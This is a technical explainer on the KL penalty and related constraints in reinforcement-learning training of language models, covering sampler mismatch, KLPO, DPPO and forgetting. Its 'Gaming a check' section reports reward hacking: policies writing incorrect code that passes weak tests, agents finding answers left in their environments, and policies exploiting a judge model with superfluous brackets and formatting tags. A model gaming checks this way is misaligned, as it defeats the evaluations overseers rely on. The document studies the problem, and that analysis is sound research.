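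On the other hand, the penalty affects how often the policy produces each of the responses that pass a correctness check. These responses all earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps them in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes gibberish followed by the right answer earns as much reward as any other.

Many developers decided that the KL penalty's drawbacks were too great. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, removed the KL term from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". *AgentMath* (2025) left it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also trained on mathematics without it. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues, however, cite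 a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. Both accounts can be right if that report describes a model earlier than K2.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a computer's command line for tasks such as installing software or processing files over dozens of steps. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks, from 20.5 to 29.6 per cent. Lambert, one of the researchers, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

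Shah and colleagues had also found that a penalty can prevent collapse. When they trained on responses from older versions of the policy, training was unstable without a penalty. Adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss stabilised it, with a coefficient of only 0.005. The studies all show that the penalty stabilises training, so the disagreement is about whether developers can get that stability with fewer drawbacks.

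GLM-5's developers did not give up on staying close to earlier models altogether. Successive stages of reinforcement learning had eroded skills from previous stages, so they added a final stage to recover them. The policy writes responses, and each token's advantage is

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where the teacher is the finished model from an earlier stage. This is $-k_1$ used as a reward, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The developers therefore removed the reverse KL from one stage and made it the entire training signal in another, where it cannot slow down learning from the reward.

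### Staying close to the sampler

An agent may take minutes to finish a task, and some tasks take much longer than others. To avoid leaving hardware idle, developers let some machines generate responses while others update the policy. By the time a response is finished, the policy may have gone through several updates. The version of the policy that generated the response is called the sampler.

The sampler and the policy can differ even when their parameters are identical, because the software for fast generation rounds numbers and orders calculations differently from the training software. GLM-5's developers found that one non-deterministic operation, which selects the earlier tokens the model attends to, ruined training within a few steps. Ivison and colleagues compute the final layer at higher numerical precision to reduce the mismatch. According to Lambert, training with their recipe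 was stable when agents took fewer than five turns and grew unstable when they took more than ten.

The reference model has nothing to do with these failures, so a penalty for drifting from it is at best an indirect remedy. Newer recipes instead restrict the difference between the policy and the sampler. GLM-5's recipe divides the probability the training software gives a token by the probability the generation software gave it, with both using the same version of the model. If the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, the token does not contribute to the update.

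Ivison and colleagues used divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Lambert traces to a 2026 paper by Qi and colleagues. DPPO excludes tokens based on an estimate of total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions. If we count every other token as a single alternative, total variation is the difference between a token's old and new probabilities. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and another's falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The first has a ratio of 5, far outside PPO's usual clipping range, although the distribution has barely changed. The second has a ratio of 0.84, inside the range, although 15 per cent of the probability has moved to other tokens. Total variation is 0.0004 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so DPPO would exclude the second token before the first.

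A more recent proposal puts the sampler inside the KL term. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, last revised on 5 October 2026, calls the method KLPO. For a sampler $\mu$, the optimal policy has the familiar form $\mu\, e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. Taking logarithms gives an equation for every response:

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - c(x)$$

KLPO trains the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The constant $c(x)$ equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$, which nobody can compute directly, so the method replaces it with the sampler's average reward plus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$. Suppose the sampler gives two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time. At that policy, the replacement exactly equals $\ln Z$, and both are about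 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62.

Methods that learn from another policy's responses usually weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the other. If each token in a 1,000-token response is 1 per cent more likely under the current policy, that ratio is about 21,000. KLPO uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 10. One version needs only one response per prompt and no value model, which saves considerable computation when each response is a long task. The contributions Zhang lists are derivations and proofs, which don't establish whether KLPO trains better agents.

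Keeping the policy close to the latest sampler limits how fast it changes but not how far it can move in total. Suppose response A scores 1 higher than response B and $\beta$ is 1. With a fixed reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 2.7, however long training lasts. If the reference is instead the latest sampler and every round reaches its optimum, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 each round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds.

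### RL's Razor

Without a penalty to limit its total distance from the original model, a policy might lose its earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does. According to Lambert, they found that $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting on old tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$), where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained policy. They also argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

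A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra 30 per cent of the time and by geometry 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning reinforces the successes it samples, nearly all of which use algebra. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the two methods in their original proportions has a reverse KL from the original model of 1.2 nats. If the model is instead fine-tuned on demonstrations that all use geometry, a perfect imitator also solves every problem, but its reverse KL is 4.6 nats.

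Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the policy's own responses, and found no noticeable effect from lowering the probability of bad responses. Lambert also cites a 2025 study of visual navigation by Chu and colleagues. When they tested the models with directions changed from north and east to left and right, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent.

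The claim that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model, though, only compares policies that do equally well on the new task, so the KL divergence can still be large. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence kept growing without a penalty. The policy that wrote "These These These sound flowed" also learned from its own outputs, but the nearest policy with a very high reward was still far from sensible English. *RL's Razor* supports leaving out the penalty only if the original model can already earn the reward by doing the task properly.

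Forgetting correlates closely with KL divergence across training runs, which could be an argument for a penalty, since a penalty reduces the divergence. But the correlation does not guarantee that forcing the divergence down will prevent forgetting, especially if the penalty covers only the prompts used in training. A much stronger penalty did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading comprehension.

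### Gaming a check

Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That is plausible for an arithmetic problem with one known answer, but a test suite, like a reward model, is a proxy. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the policy learned to write incorrect code that passed simple tests.

Automatically generated tasks often have weak checks. Ivison and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to inspect the tasks they had generated for their terminal agents and then repair them. Before the repairs, the model classified 76.4 per cent of the tasks as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 per cent as leaving the answer somewhere the agent could find it. These figures are one model's judgements, and they count opportunities for cheating rather than actual cheating. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal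 Agents* (2026) cites a dataset, *Terminal Wrench*, that also records actual cheating, with 3,632 examples of exploits in 331 environments.

A policy can also neglect part of a task even when the check is correct. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without regularisation. After the first 250 updates, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest. When they trained smaller models on school mathematics, the policy concentrated on a separate reward for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers.

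The clearest result comes from replacing the exact check with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' real accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| | Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | Exact check, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
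| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty made the smaller policy clearly worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge and no penalty, the larger policy lost the ability to solve some problems it could solve before training. Policies exploited the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. Access to the right answer did not prevent this, because the policy could still influence how the judge interpreted the response, so a reward may not be robust even when the task has a verifiable answer.

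The KL penalty probably worked here because a pretrained model rarely writes piles of brackets. It should help much less against an agent that opens a file containing the answer, or writes code for the specific cases in a test. Those are ordinary things for a programmer to type, so the reference model may give them a fairly high probability, as GPT-2 did with sentences copied from an article. Fixing the check is a more direct solution.

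### Where a learned reward still needs a constraint

Training a model to answer a frightened patient, write a short story or handle most other conversation still depends on learned rewards, from a reward model or a judge. The original reason for the penalty still applies to these tasks, because under the bound by Tang and colleagues, a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Limiting drift from the sampler does not solve this, because the sampler moves with the policy while the reward model's data stays fixed. Developers need either to constrain the policy to a fixed reference policy near that data or to collect new labels as the policy moves.

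Staying close to a fixed reference model also has limits. Tang and colleagues separate the mismatch into a part due to new kinds of response and a part due to new kinds of prompt, and staying close to the reference model reduces only the first. They also analyse clipping each response's log-ratio, a common way to keep rare, extreme values from destabilising training. If the limit is 5 and a response has a log-ratio of 12, making that response even more likely does not increase its penalty. Clipping reduces noise but introduces an error in the objective that more data does not remove.

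Gao and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues reached different conclusions about how much the penalty improves real quality. Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. For general conversation, GLM-5's reward combines fixed rules, ordinary reward models and generative ones. Its report describes ordinary reward models as the most efficient to train with but easier to exploit, and generative ones as more robust but noisier. Its developers also include responses by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

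One model can learn from both kinds of reward, with a different penalty for each. The closed-form optimum applies to each prompt separately, so a developer could set $\beta$ to zero for arithmetic and keep it positive for advice. However, the model uses the same parameters for both, so training on arithmetic without the penalty could still change how it gives advice.
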